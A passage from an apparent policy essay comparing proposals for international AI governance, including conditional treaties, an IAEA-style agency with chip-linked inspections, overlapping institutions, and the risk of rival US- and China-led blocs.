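| Conditional treaty | Possible, but each would want to control its own pauses | Only as well as the tests work | If chip suppliers cooperate | Tests can change quickly; the threshold needs regular revision |
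| Martin and Kelly | If both think racing is very dangerous | If auditors get real access | Mainly through the rival's return to racing | Better than a fixed cap on compute |
| Trager | Possible if the standards are modest | Laws easily, conduct less so | For smaller countries; doubtful for the two leaders | Yes, if members can agree |

American law adds another obstacle, since a formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls this a "non-starter" in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal directly after an AI incident that kills many people, but says nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China has stopped.

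A deal between leaders or a summit declaration doesn't need Senate approval, but a later president can abandon it as easily as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. If a deal came suddenly after a disaster, it would also need chip registers and regulators who already knew the laboratories. The body Trager proposes could help create these even if its standards were modest. RAND recommends a similar approach.

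### One agency or several

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT and built on existing export controls, would support the agency. Linking chip supply to inspection would mean that a country that broke the rules could lose access to chips.

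Klein and Patrick, in their Carnegie Endowment paper, expect several overlapping bodies rather than a single agency. The problems AI raises differ widely, and the states willing to cooperate on one may not be the states needed for another. The United States and China could work together on test methods while disagreeing about limits, and poorer countries could get technical help without waiting for either. A powerful opponent could also abandon a single agency more easily, as the United States abandoned UNESCO.

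The Indian Express proposes dividing the work among several mechanisms. National law would bind the laboratories, agreed levels of capability would trigger tests, governments would report incidents across borders, and a scientific panel would establish shared facts. Only the most capable systems would face IAEA-style inspections. This would limit intrusive inspections, but they would still need American and Chinese consent.

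The history of cyber diplomacy gives limited support to overlapping bodies. A UN expert group agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, then deadlocked. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival groups, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021, so the split did not undo the earlier agreement, though the norms are still not binding.

AI could divide in a more damaging way, into rival groups led by China and the United States. China has launched its World AI Cooperation Organisation. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, some people in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. If each group adopted its own safety standards and traded mainly with its own members, exclusion would no longer put much pressure on either leader. Developers could still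 comply with both sets of standards for a while, as long as neither group required its members to refuse the other's chips or models.
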